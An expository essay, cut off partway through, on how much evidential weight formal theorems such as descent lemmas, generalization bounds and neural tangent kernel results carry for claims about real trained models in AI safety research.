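# How much weight formal theorems should carry in empirical AI safety papers

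## What a theorem can show about a trained model

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model, or take one that a company has trained, and measure what it does. Many papers also include a mathematical theorem to support the same claim as the experiments. The theorem might concern how well a model will do on data it was not trained on, or whether a capable system will tend to seek power.

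Experiments and theorems are awkward to combine as evidence. An experiment covers only the models that the researchers tested, and the next model may behave differently. A theorem has no exceptions, but it proves only that a conclusion follows if certain assumptions hold. Safety researchers usually want to establish the conclusion itself for a real system, and the assumptions are often false for real systems, for example when they include an infinitely wide network.

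A result's evidential weight is how much it should change a reader's confidence in a claim about real systems. For a theorem, that weight depends on whether the proof is correct, whether the assumptions hold closely enough in the real system for the conclusion to carry over, and whether the formal conclusion is the same claim that the paper makes in words. Peer review tends to emphasize the proof. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, makes correctness the primary criterion for theory papers in its reviewing guidelines, and instructs reviewers to weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. A paper can meet these criteria and still give readers little reason to believe anything new about a trained model.

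### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, with many adjustable values called parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training setup by the network's architecture, the data, an objective, and a rule for updating the parameters.

The objective is usually a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. For a language model the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that really comes next. Gradient descent is the basic method for lowering it. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, computes a new gradient and repeats:

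new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate, or step size. In practice, each step uses the gradient on a small batch of the data, which makes the steps noisy but requires much less computation.

Training error is a network's error on the examples it learned from, and test error is its error on new ones. The two can differ greatly because modern networks are typically overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data and could in principle memorize it. Classical learning theory gave clear guarantees for simple models with few parameters, but according to Simon and colleagues, neural networks do better in both training and testing than that theory can guarantee or explain.

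Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed examples with trial and error. The model acts in an environment, a program or a person gives the outcome a score, called the reward, and training shifts the model towards behaviour that scored well. The model's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible expected reward. A trained policy is the one the model has when training stops, and it need not be optimal.

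### A theorem about going downhill

An old result in optimization, often called the descent lemma, shows how far apart the three questions can lie. Suppose the curvature of the loss never exceeds some number K in any direction. Then one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least

η × (1 − ηK/2) × (length of the gradient)²

If η is smaller than 2/K, the bracket is positive, and the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero.

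The loss ½ax² illustrates the threshold in one dimension. Its curvature is a and its minimum is at zero. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. With a = 20 and η = 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8, so x changes sign at each step but gets closer to zero. With η = 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, so x still changes sign but gets farther from zero.

The lemma's proof is short and undisputed, but its assumption that the curvature stays below 2/η, where η is the step size, can fail in training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with gradient descent on the full dataset and tracked the largest curvature at each point, which they call the sharpness. It rose to 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value for most of the remaining training, while the loss fluctuated in the short term but fell over longer periods.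 Smaller steps can keep the sharpness below the threshold, but they slow training. One small network took 3,700 iterations at a step size that stayed below the threshold and 1,000 at a larger one. In a standard image-recognition network trained with near-infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so meeting the lemma's condition throughout would require a step size below 0.001. Cohen and colleagues call such step sizes completely unreasonable for standard networks on their image dataset.

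The lemma's conclusion that the loss falls at every step is false for these networks. The loss does fall in the long run, but for reasons that are not in the proof. Neither claim is about test error, let alone how a model behaves once people use it, so an author who cites the lemma as evidence that "training works" is making a different claim from the lemma's.

These experiments also have a gap, since they train on the full dataset at once, which hardly anyone does in practice. Cohen and colleagues note that with small batches the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, though step size and batch size still strongly influence it. Theorists have since built on the full-batch results. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives a smooth model of training at the edge of stability that reproduces the spikes in the loss, and *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives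 a related model as the formal limit of gradient descent under stated conditions. The second paper also notes that theorists still largely model gradient descent in deep learning as if its steps were infinitely small.

### Common idealizations

An idealization is a deliberate simplification that makes a proof possible. The assumption gap is the difference between what a theorem assumes and what happens in the training or deployment it is cited for. A few idealizations recur throughout machine learning theory. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) gives the training details of six language models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, so the assumption gap is easy to state for these models.

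| Idealization | What the proof assumes | What happened in the *K2-Horizon* runs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimizer | Training reaches the lowest possible loss, or an optimal policy | Five of six models ended pre-training on a set token budget, with the learning rate still at its peak |
| Tiny steps | The parameters flow smoothly downhill | Peak learning rates of 0.00014 to 0.0008; the largest model had loss spikes that forced the team to rewind to earlier checkpoints |
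| Infinite width | Each layer has endlessly many units | Layers 1,536 to 6,144 units wide |
| Infinite data | The model sees the whole distribution of possible examples | 5 to 22 trillion tokens, in a mix that the team chose |
| Simplified loss | One convenient objective, such as squared error, throughout | Next-token prediction, then for the largest model reinforcement learning in five domains, a merger of the resulting models, and training on demonstrations |

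Reinforcement learning in particular can be short. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another openly documented family of language models, this stage lasted 480 steps for the 8-billion-parameter model and 180 steps for the 70-billion-parameter one. That may be plenty for the purpose, but there is no reason to expect it to produce an optimal policy.

A theorem can be useful even if it relies on a false idealization. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles, but as Simon and colleagues point out, it accurately describes real parcels of gas. In *Infinite Idealizations*, the philosopher John Norton explains that such limits can work because some properties of a system settle to stable values once it has very many components, so the value in the limit is close to the value for a large finite system. Many theorists hope that practical neural networks are likewise noisy, finite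 approximations to infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the "Discretization Hypothesis". Nobody has yet made this hypothesis precise or proved it.

Limits can also mislead. Norton (2012) warns in *Approximation and Idealization* that a system produced by a limiting process can have unexpected and even inconsistent properties. For example, as a ball of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. Its shape approaches an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1, for which the ratio is 2. The cylinder therefore gives the wrong ratio for an ellipsoid, however long it is.

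An idealization should be faithful, meaning that the theorem's conclusion still holds, at least approximately, for the real system. Whether it is faithful depends on the conclusion. For example, assuming that training takes tiny steps is faithful if the theorem concludes that the loss falls over thousands of steps, but not if it concludes that the loss falls at every step.

A mismatch between a theorem's assumptions and real training can have worse effects than a bumpy loss curve. In the forum discussion under *why theorems a brief defence*, a commenter imagined a team with a machine-checked proof that its training plan would produce a safe system. Midway through training, the parameters reach a point where the loss slopes down on two sides. The team's equations, which assume infinitely small steps, predict that the model will go down one side. The real step size takes it down the other and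 produces a lethal system. Another participant replied that the team had done theorems badly, because it should have tested its preconditions before relying on them. Both points seem right. The story is a good reason to measure how far the equations depart from real training, but it isn't an objection to theorems for which researchers have done this.

### Putting numbers on the gap

Elementary probability gives a way to combine these considerations. Let C be the claim about the real system. Then

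P(C) = P(C | faithful) × P(faithful) + P(C | not faithful) × P(not faithful)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term covers the case where the real system behaves like the idealized one in the respect that matters, and the second covers the case where it does not.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same rule to flawed arguments about catastrophic risk. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues were concerned with very small probabilities, so applying their method to theorems is an adaptation. But they note that the reasoning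 is symmetric, and that doubts about an argument should also lower extremely high estimates. A proof is the extreme case because it gives C a probability of 1 inside the idealized model.

Take a reader who thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the idealization is faithful, and who would give C a probability of 0.3 if it is not. With a correct proof in hand, the calculation is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

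If experiments raise the chance of faithfulness to 0.8, the total becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Checking the proof again adds much less if the reader is already 99% sure of it. Going to complete certainty adds at most 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 in the original case, and at most 0.008 when the chance of faithfulness is 0.8. Once a proof has survived competent checking, further effort is therefore better spent on the assumptions. But if the reader is only 60% sure of the proof, settling it could add as much as 0.16 in the original case.

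How much the proof contributed to the 0.58 depends on what the reader believed before. If C already looked 90% likely inside the idealized model, perhaps because simulations of the model kept showing it, the total before the proof was 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the proof raised it by 0.04. If C had looked 50% likely, the total was 0.38, and the proof raised it by 0.20. The proof adds the chance that the idealized model is faithful multiplied by the doubt about C that it removed inside that model. By this measure, a theorem adds very little if it confirms what everyone expected of an idealization that few people trust, however hard it was to prove.

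Experiments on trained models can also support C independently of the theorem. If they raise the probability of C when the idealization is unfaithful from 0.3 to 0.7, the original total of 0.58 rises to 0.82. Papers that report both a theorem and experiments seldom separate this support from evidence that the idealization is faithful, so readers have to separate them to work out what the theorem contributed.

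The rule leaves out the possibility that the formal conclusion, C, differs from the claim in words. Suppose the sentence in the paper's abstract is true in 70% of the cases where C is true and in 20% of those where C is false. If the reader's probability for C is 0.58, the probability for the sentence is 0.58 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.49. The wording alone lowers the probability by 0.09, which is more than most errors in a published proof are likely to lower it.

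The rule is also crude because it uses only two cases, while faithfulness comes in degrees. A conclusion may hold for wide networks and weaken steadily for narrower ones, or hold for most inputs and fail for a few that matter. A more careful calculation would use a range of cases. The numbers are also judgements, and two competent readers may differ by a factor of two. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this about their own inputs, and say that the probability of the event given a flawed argument is generally the harder one to estimate. Even so, for almost any plausible inputs, raising confidence in a proof from 99% to 100% matters less than a substantial change in the chance that its assumptions are good enough.

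### What the theorem is for

How good a theorem needs to be depends on its purpose in the paper. Authors often leave that purpose unstated, and readers can easily assume that a theorem that serves one purpose also serves another. For example, authors might explain a failure in a toy model, then promise in the abstract that a remedy will work.

A guarantee is a claim that something will hold or that a failure cannot happen. Of all the uses of a theorem, this one requires assumptions that match reality most closely, because a single violated assumption can void the guarantee. The assumptions must also hold where the model is used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the example of a robustness guarantee whose threat model, the set of disturbances it covers, differs from the way data naturally changes. Such a guarantee can be valid and still cover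 few of the errors that users will meet.

A theorem can help explain a trained model's behavior even if its numbers are wrong, as long as the mechanism is right. The proof shows that some cause is sufficient for an effect in a simple setting, but not whether the same cause is at work in the real network. Interventions are the best way to find out. Cohen and colleagues thought that the step size limited the sharpness, so they let a network train until the sharpness levelled off and then cut the step size by a third. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new, higher threshold. This is much better evidence for the mechanism than a curve with the expected shape.

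A theorem that makes correct predictions can deserve weight even if its assumptions are badly false. The best predictions are out-of-sample, meaning that they concern cases nobody used to build or fit the theory. The sharpness threshold is derived for quadratic functions, though neural network losses are not quadratic. The same mathematics gives a different threshold for gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one. For the standard form of momentum, the threshold is (2 + 2β)/η. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, that is 380, compared with 200 without momentum. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with momentum at several values of β, and each time the sharpness rose to the predicted level and stopped there.

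A theorem can also provide a counterexample to a general claim, even if its assumptions hardly match the trained model. One case where a method provably fails is enough to refute the claim that it always works, even if the case is contrived, as long as the claim covers it. For example, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single learning strategy can generalize on completely arbitrary data, which refutes any claim that an algorithm will learn well whatever the data. The theorem doesn't show how often learning fails on text or images, which are far from arbitrary. Simon and colleagues infer from it that deep learning must rely on structure that real datasets share. The usual mistake with such results is to conclude that a method doesn't usually work when the theorem shows only that it doesn't always work.

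Finally, a theorem can guide design by suggesting a method for engineers to test. The analysis of infinitely wide networks led to a recipe for scaling the learning rate and the initial parameters with width, so that developers can tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. The recipe works, although Simon and colleagues say that the theory behind it is asymptotic and does not fully account for its success. The K2 Team instead set learning rates by a rule it had fitted to small experiments, in which the best rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of parameters. Engineers have to judge either rule by how well the large model trains. A theorem can be valuable to them while adding little confidence that its assumptions describe the network, because a method can work even if the theory that suggested it describes the network poorly.

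## Generalization bounds for deep networks

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on a model's error on new data, computed from its training data and some measure of its complexity. A tight bound for a large network would certify how well the network will perform on new data, and might also explain why overparameterized networks learn anything beyond their training examples. For years, though, nearly all bounds for deep networks were vacuous, meaning too weak to rule anything out, such as a proof that the error rate is at most 300%.

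### The simplest bound

Take one fixed model and n examples that played no part in training it, drawn independently from the same source as future data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the model's true error exceeds its error on those examples by t or more:

probability ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.01, t is about 0.015. A developer who measures an error of 5% on such a set can be 99% confident that the true error is below about 6.5%, whatever the size of the network.

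This reasoning fails if the n examples are the training data, for a reason given in Nagarajan (2021), *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. Every model has some unlucky datasets, on which it looks much better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that these datasets are rare for each model but doesn't identify them. Training selects the model after the dataset is fixed, so it can easily select one for which that dataset is unlucky, such as a model that has memorized it.

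Uniform convergence gets around the problem by requiring training error and true error to be close for every model that training could have selected, all at once. Suppose these models form a finite set H with |H| members. The probability that at least one of them has a gap of t or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, |H| × exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives a bound that holds for the whole set with probability at least 1 − δ:

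gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The proof is easy to check, and the assumptions are mild by the standards of learning theory. But a network with 10 million 32-bit parameters has 2^320,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 222 million. With 50,000 training images, the bound on the gap is 47, or 4,700 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 11 billion images. With 50,000 images, the formula gives 10 points only if about 1,400 bits are enough to pick out any model in H, which is about the size of a 180-character sentence in a text file.

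The theorem is true of this network, but its evidential weight is zero, since everyone already knew that an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

### The random-label experiment

Counting every possible setting of the parameters is a crude measure of what an architecture can represent, and theorists had subtler ones. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues published an experiment showing that no such measure would be enough. As Nagarajan recounts it, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, reaches zero training error and does well on new images. The experimenters then gave every training image a random label and trained the same network with the same algorithm. It again reached zero training error, but it did no better than guessing on test images because there was no pattern to learn.

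Some bounds depend only on the architecture and the number of examples, and hold for every source of data. A network that fits its random training labels perfectly still gets nine out of ten new examples wrong when there are ten classes, so its gap is 90 points and any such bound must be at least that large. The architecture and the number of examples are the same when the labels are real, so the bound is the same too, and no better proof can bring it below 90 points, even if the real gap is small.

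A bound that depended on the particular network found by training could help. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, offered a precedent, since their bounds depend on the norm of the weights (their overall size) rather than their number. If training on random labels produces larger norms than training on real labels, a bound based on norms can be higher for the network trained on random labels. Theorists later published many bounds of this kind.

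### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data normally reduces test error, so a bound that explains generalization should shrink as the data grows. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked whether the new bounds shrink this way. They trained five-layer networks on different amounts of data from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, updating the parameters after each example. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one once the network classified 99% of its training data correctly by a fixed margin.

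Test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error dropped by about 63% and the bounds grew almost fivefold. The bounds have √m in the denominator, but the norms in the numerator, such as the distance the weights had moved from their starting point, grew faster. In this respect the bounds were worse than the older ones they refined, which were based on counting parameters and shrank as data was added.

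The effect was milder with larger batches, and a better choice of norm might conceivably have removed it. So Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case where they could prove that uniform convergence itself was the cause. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, a short signal that reveals the label, and a noise vector of D random numbers, with D much larger than m. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and predicts the sign of the total. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step. Afterwards the signal weights point in the right direction, and the noise weights are the sum of all the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

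With the paper's constants, the signal always contributes 4 to the score in favour of the correct label. On a new example the noise contributes almost nothing, because in so many dimensions a new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the old ones, so the classifier gets nearly every new example right. On a training example, that example's own noise vector is part of the weights and adds about 32, for a total of about 36. Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set, while keeping the signals and labels the same, changes the noise contribution to about −32 and the total to about −28, so the classifier gets every one of the altered examples wrong.

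Reversed noise is exactly as probable as the original noise, so the reversed dataset is as likely as the original. Uniform convergence lets a theorist exclude a fraction δ of datasets as unlucky, but the theorist must exclude the same datasets for all classifiers. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that for any δ up to 1/4, whichever datasets are excluded, some dataset and its reversed version both remain. The classifier learned from that dataset has a true error below some small ε but an error of 1 on the reversed version. The bound must cover the difference, so it is at least 1 − ε. This holds even if H contains only classifiers that training produces, all with true error below ε.

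The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between measured and true error in both directions. On the reversed dataset, the classifier's measured error is far higher than its true error. This is harmless to someone worried about overfitting, and a purely one-sided bound could ignore it, but existing techniques are two-sided. Theorists usually state PAC-Bayes bounds in one-sided form, but these are also nearly vacuous in these examples. The theorem may not apply to networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, or to networks modified after training. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a tiny classifier with a good bound, but that bound doesn't apply to the original classifier.

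The example is also artificial, since ordinary networks are not trained with one gradient step on Gaussian noise. Nagarajan and Kolter partly addressed this by testing a two-layer network of 100,000 units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of slightly different radius. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000, though it did well on new data. For deep networks in general, they only conjecture that training finds a function that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities near the training data.

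The theorem is a counterexample to the idea that a two-sided bound must become useful once H is small enough. It doesn't show that the method fails for image classifiers. The MNIST measurements bear more directly on that question, and they should have influenced readers more than the proof did.

### Do the measures track generalization?

A bound that is too loose to estimate error usefully can still be informative if it is larger for networks that generalize worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* for more than 40 measures, some from bounds and some from experiments. They varied seven training settings, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, with three values each, which gives 2,187 networks. With repetitions and a second image dataset, they trained over 10,000. They aimed to stop every network at the same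 training loss, because otherwise the loss alone would have predicted much of the result.

They scored each measure by Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A τ of 1 means the measure puts the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps, −1 means the reverse order, and an unrelated measure would get 0.

| Measure | Kendall's τ on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Bound from the product of the layers' spectral norms (how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 |
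| Distance of the weights from their starting point | −0.26 |
| Bound from VC dimension (how many points the architecture can label in every possible way) | −0.25 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 |
| Path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network | 0.37 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 |
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to each parameter's size | 0.48 |
| The true gap plus random noise of about 2 points, for comparison | 0.71 |

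The spectral bound ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly. Although it is a valid theorem, choosing between two of these networks at random would have worked better than using it. The best measure was sharpness, which here means how little one can change the parameters before training error rises noticeably. This is related to the curvature that Cohen and colleagues tracked, but not identical to it. The sharpness bound is always numerically looser than the corresponding PAC-Bayes bound, but it ranked the networks better, so a tighter bound is not necessarily a better predictor.

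Even a fairly high τ can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results. On this average, the depth-only measure scored 0.11 and scaled sharpness scored 0.52.

In a 2020 follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages of this kind can hide failures, and argued for testing how robust a measure is across settings. In the original results, for example, the plain sharpness bound scored 0.82 when only depth changed, but −0.36 when only dropout changed (dropout switches off random units during training). If the theory behind the bound explained generalization, the score should not turn negative when a developer adjusts dropout.

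Part of the trouble may be unavoidable. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound can be tight for every learning algorithm and every data source if it depends only on the training set, the trained model and the set of possible models. A small example shows the main idea. Suppose a network can label a fixed collection of images in any way at all, and is trained on half of them. If the true labels match the trained model everywhere, its error is 0. If the labels of the unseen half are instead coin flips, the model gets about half of those wrong, so its overall error is about 1/4. The training set and the model are identical in both cases, so any estimate of the error based on them is off by at least about 1/8 in one case.

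Knowing which algorithm produced the model helps only partly in deriving a tight bound. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns certain families of functions well, no bound for that algorithm can be tight on all data sources.

This theorem also has an assumption gap. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, it includes labels that have nothing to do with the images, and nobody deploys a classifier on such data. A bound can still be tight for a particular network on particular photographs. The result does establish that tightness has to come from an assumption about the data or the algorithm, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that authors state that assumption in the theorem. They acknowledge that other researchers may not care about uniform tightness, or may think existing bounds fall outside the result.

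### Recovery through compression

The derivation for a finite set gave every model an equal share of the failure probability δ. The shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, choose a probability distribution P over the models, called a prior, and give model h the share δ × P(h). The shares still sum to at most δ, and the same algebra gives

gap ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With a uniform prior, this is the old bound. If the prior instead favours models with short descriptions, so that a model that compresses to b bits gets a probability of about 2^−b, then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69b and the bound no longer depends on the number of parameters. A network that could have memorized random labels still gets a small bound if the function it learned compresses to a small file.

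PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to randomized models, whose weights vary at random around central values. The complexity term measures how far training has moved the distribution of weights from the prior. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy searched for a distribution that minimized the bound, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. The guarantee covered the randomized network, not the single network a developer would normally train.

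Language models posed a further problem because the words in a document are not independent. Researchers can treat whole documents as the examples, but Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Earlier researchers who took this approach got non-vacuous bounds only by compressing models more than a hundredfold, which severely hurt performance. Finzi and colleagues instead built on a method that keeps each context fixed and treats only the next token as random, so every token counts as data.

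They give a typical calculation for a model with 20 training tokens per parameter, stored at 3 bits per parameter. Its description takes 0.15 bits per training token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the certified loss is about 3.8, compared with about 11 for blind guessing. A loss of 2 nats means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The certified loss corresponds to 45 tokens, and a vacuous bound would correspond to all 50,000. On Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, they found that the bound improved as the models grew.

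Shorter descriptions of a model give better bounds, and *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to describe a model in about 1 bit per parameter. A student model generates candidate training samples for itself, and a stronger teacher model picks which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the starting model and the list of picks can rebuild the student exactly, so the list is a complete description. The picks take few bits to record when the student and teacher nearly agree. For billion-parameter language models, the resulting bounds beat those from 4-bit compression, even on the generous assumption that 4-bit compression does no damage to the model.

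Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, now has non-vacuous bounds too. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) take the base model as given and count only the bits needed to describe what fine-tuning changed. As an illustration, with 10,000 training prompts, many sampled answers per prompt and 95% confidence, their formula would deduct about 9 points of accuracy for a 200-bit change. An ordinary update of a million 16-bit numbers would lead to a deduction of over 2,000 points, which makes the bound vacuous.

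They therefore train a full-strength teacher first, then train a student to imitate it while changing very few numbers, as few as one. The students kept 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The bounds cover mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries.

| Bound | Certified | Measured |
|---|---|---|
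| Finite set, 10 million parameters, 50,000 images | Gap of at most 4,700 points | Can't exceed 100 points |
| Finzi and colleagues, typical language model | Loss of at most about 3.8 nats per token | Training loss of about 2 nats |
| Zhu and colleagues, four reasoning tasks | Accuracy 9–51% above the base model's | Fine-tuned models 6–11% above the certified accuracy |
| 10,000 held-out examples, 99% confidence | Error at most 1.5 points above the measured error | Whatever the test finds |

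Bounds that require no compression would be more convenient, but claims to have proved them need checking. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, list certified error rates for 30 unaltered networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the simplest version, each network's certified error is its training error plus 36.65 percentage points. The random-label experiment is a quick test of this result. A lookup table that memorized random labels for the training images would have a training error of zero and a certified error of 36.65%, but its true error would be 99.9%. The theorem has no condition that excludes the lookup table, so it can't be correct as stated. The proof appears to treat the trained model as independent of its training data, which is the same mistake as applying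 Hoeffding's inequality directly to the training set.

### What a certificate covers

The bounds for language models apply to a different model from the one people would normally use. Finzi and colleagues certify a version with coarsely rounded parameters. They also mix its predictions with a little uniform guessing, because otherwise a single confident mistake could make the loss arbitrarily large. Zhu and colleagues certify the compressed student, not its teacher. A developer could remove this mismatch by deploying the certified model and accepting worse performance.

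The restriction to familiar data is harder to remove. The language-model bound concerns the next token after a context from the training data, and Finzi and colleagues note that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more. The reinforcement learning bound assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that shift between training and deployment. They offer a version for a different distribution, but it requires labelled examples from that distribution. With those examples, the compression term disappears and the bound is essentially the held-out test from the start of this section.

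Safety failures are often rare in training but common under attack. Suppose that one training prompt in a thousand is a dangerous request, and that the model mishandles all of them. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to its average error, far less than the slack in any bound in the table. If an attacker sends only dangerous requests, the model fails every time. The bound is still valid, because it covers only the average error over the original mix of prompts.

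Even on familiar data, a held-out test usually gives a tighter guarantee than a compression bound, and its guarantee applies to the unmodified model. Compression bounds should therefore add very little to anyone's confidence in how well a particular model performs. They are more useful as evidence about why it performs well.

### True bounds and explanations

Nagarajan distinguishes between using a bound to predict how well a network will do and using it to explain why. A held-out test is excellent for prediction, but as an explanation it amounts to saying that the network does well on new data because it did well on other new data. He suggests that an explanation should use no more information than the learning algorithm had, which rules out held-out examples. Prediction has no such restriction, and he found that the rate at which models disagree on unlabelled data gives a very precise estimate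 of test error.

An explanatory bound should rise and fall with the real gap between training and test error, even if it isn't numerically tight. Nagarajan and Kolter asked that a bound be small, apply to the network as trained, change with width and depth as the real gap does, grow when labels are noisier, and shrink with more data at the same rate as the error. They knew of no bound in 2019 that met all five criteria. The spectral bound is true, but it does badly at matching the rate at which error shrinks with more data.

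Compression bounds are better explanations. They show that a short description is sufficient for good generalization, and researchers have now found short enough descriptions for some large models. They also account for the random-label experiment, because a network that has memorized 50,000 random labels must contain all that information and can't have a short description. But they don't explain why gradient descent finds compressible functions when the data has structure. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, where the training curve is evidence that a model's complexity is low but doesn't explain why. Explaining that requires analysing the training process itself, as theorists have done for very wide networks by approximating them with kernel methods, a simpler kind of model.

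## Two theories of infinitely wide networks

A kernel method predicts the output for a new example from its similarity to each training example, as measured by a function called the kernel. Training only has to find how much each training example should count. If the kernel is fixed, this is a linear problem with a known solution. In 2018 theorists proved that a neural network becomes a kernel method as its layers grow infinitely wide, which let them analyse its training exactly.

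In that theory, a network's internal representations never change, which is an important difference from practical networks. A second theory, published in 2020, also assumes infinite width but allows the representations to change. It led to a method for tuning large language models that many developers have adopted, although recent experiments suggest that the method works partly for reasons other than those in its derivation.

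### Training with a fixed kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, built the kernel from gradients. Let f(x, θ) be the network's output on input x with parameters θ, and let θ₀ be the random parameters at the start of training. While the parameters stay close to θ₀, the output is approximately linear in them:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, taken at θ₀. A step of gradient descent on another input x′ moves the parameters along g(x′), so it changes the output on x in proportion to

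K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is large when a training step on one strongly changes the network's output on the other.

Suppose training minimizes the squared error with tiny steps. Let e be the list of errors on the training examples (output minus label), and let H be the table of kernel values for every pair of them. The errors then change at the rate

de/dt = −H e

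The equation holds for any network, but H normally changes along with the parameters. If H stays fixed, the errors split into independent patterns, and each pattern shrinks as exp(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue of H for that pattern. If every λ is positive, the errors and the training loss all go to zero. The loss may be a complicated function of the parameters, but it is a simple bowl-shaped function of the outputs, and with H fixed the outputs move toward its minimum.

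Some errors shrink much more slowly than others. Suppose two images look nearly alike, so each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.99 with the other. For the error they have in common, λ is 1.99. For the difference between their errors, λ is 0.01, so it takes 199 times as long to shrink by the same factor. If the images have different labels, the network will eventually learn to separate them, but possibly not before the developer stops training.

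Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit the kernel no longer depends on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. They also proved that every λ is positive under certain conditions, one of which is that all inputs have the same length.

A toy network from *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) helps to show why the kernel stays fixed during training in an infinitely wide network. The input is a single number. Each of n hidden units multiplies it by an input weight, and the output is the sum of the hidden units, each multiplied by an output weight. With n = 10,000 and the weights and learning rates scaled as in the kernel theory, one training step can change the output by about 2 while changing each hidden unit, which starts at a size of about 1, by only about 0.01. The output moves because these small changes add up, and their combined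 effect persists as n grows, even though the change to each unit shrinks toward zero. The kernel itself changes by only around one part in 10,000 when n = 10,000.

### Required widths and measured agreement

Theorists also proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in finite networks that are wide enough. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes the early results as covering networks much wider than the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the paper's networks trained on it had 1,024 channels per layer (channels are the image-network counterpart of units). Large language models are even further from that condition, because their layers are typically thousands of units wide and they train on trillions of tokens.

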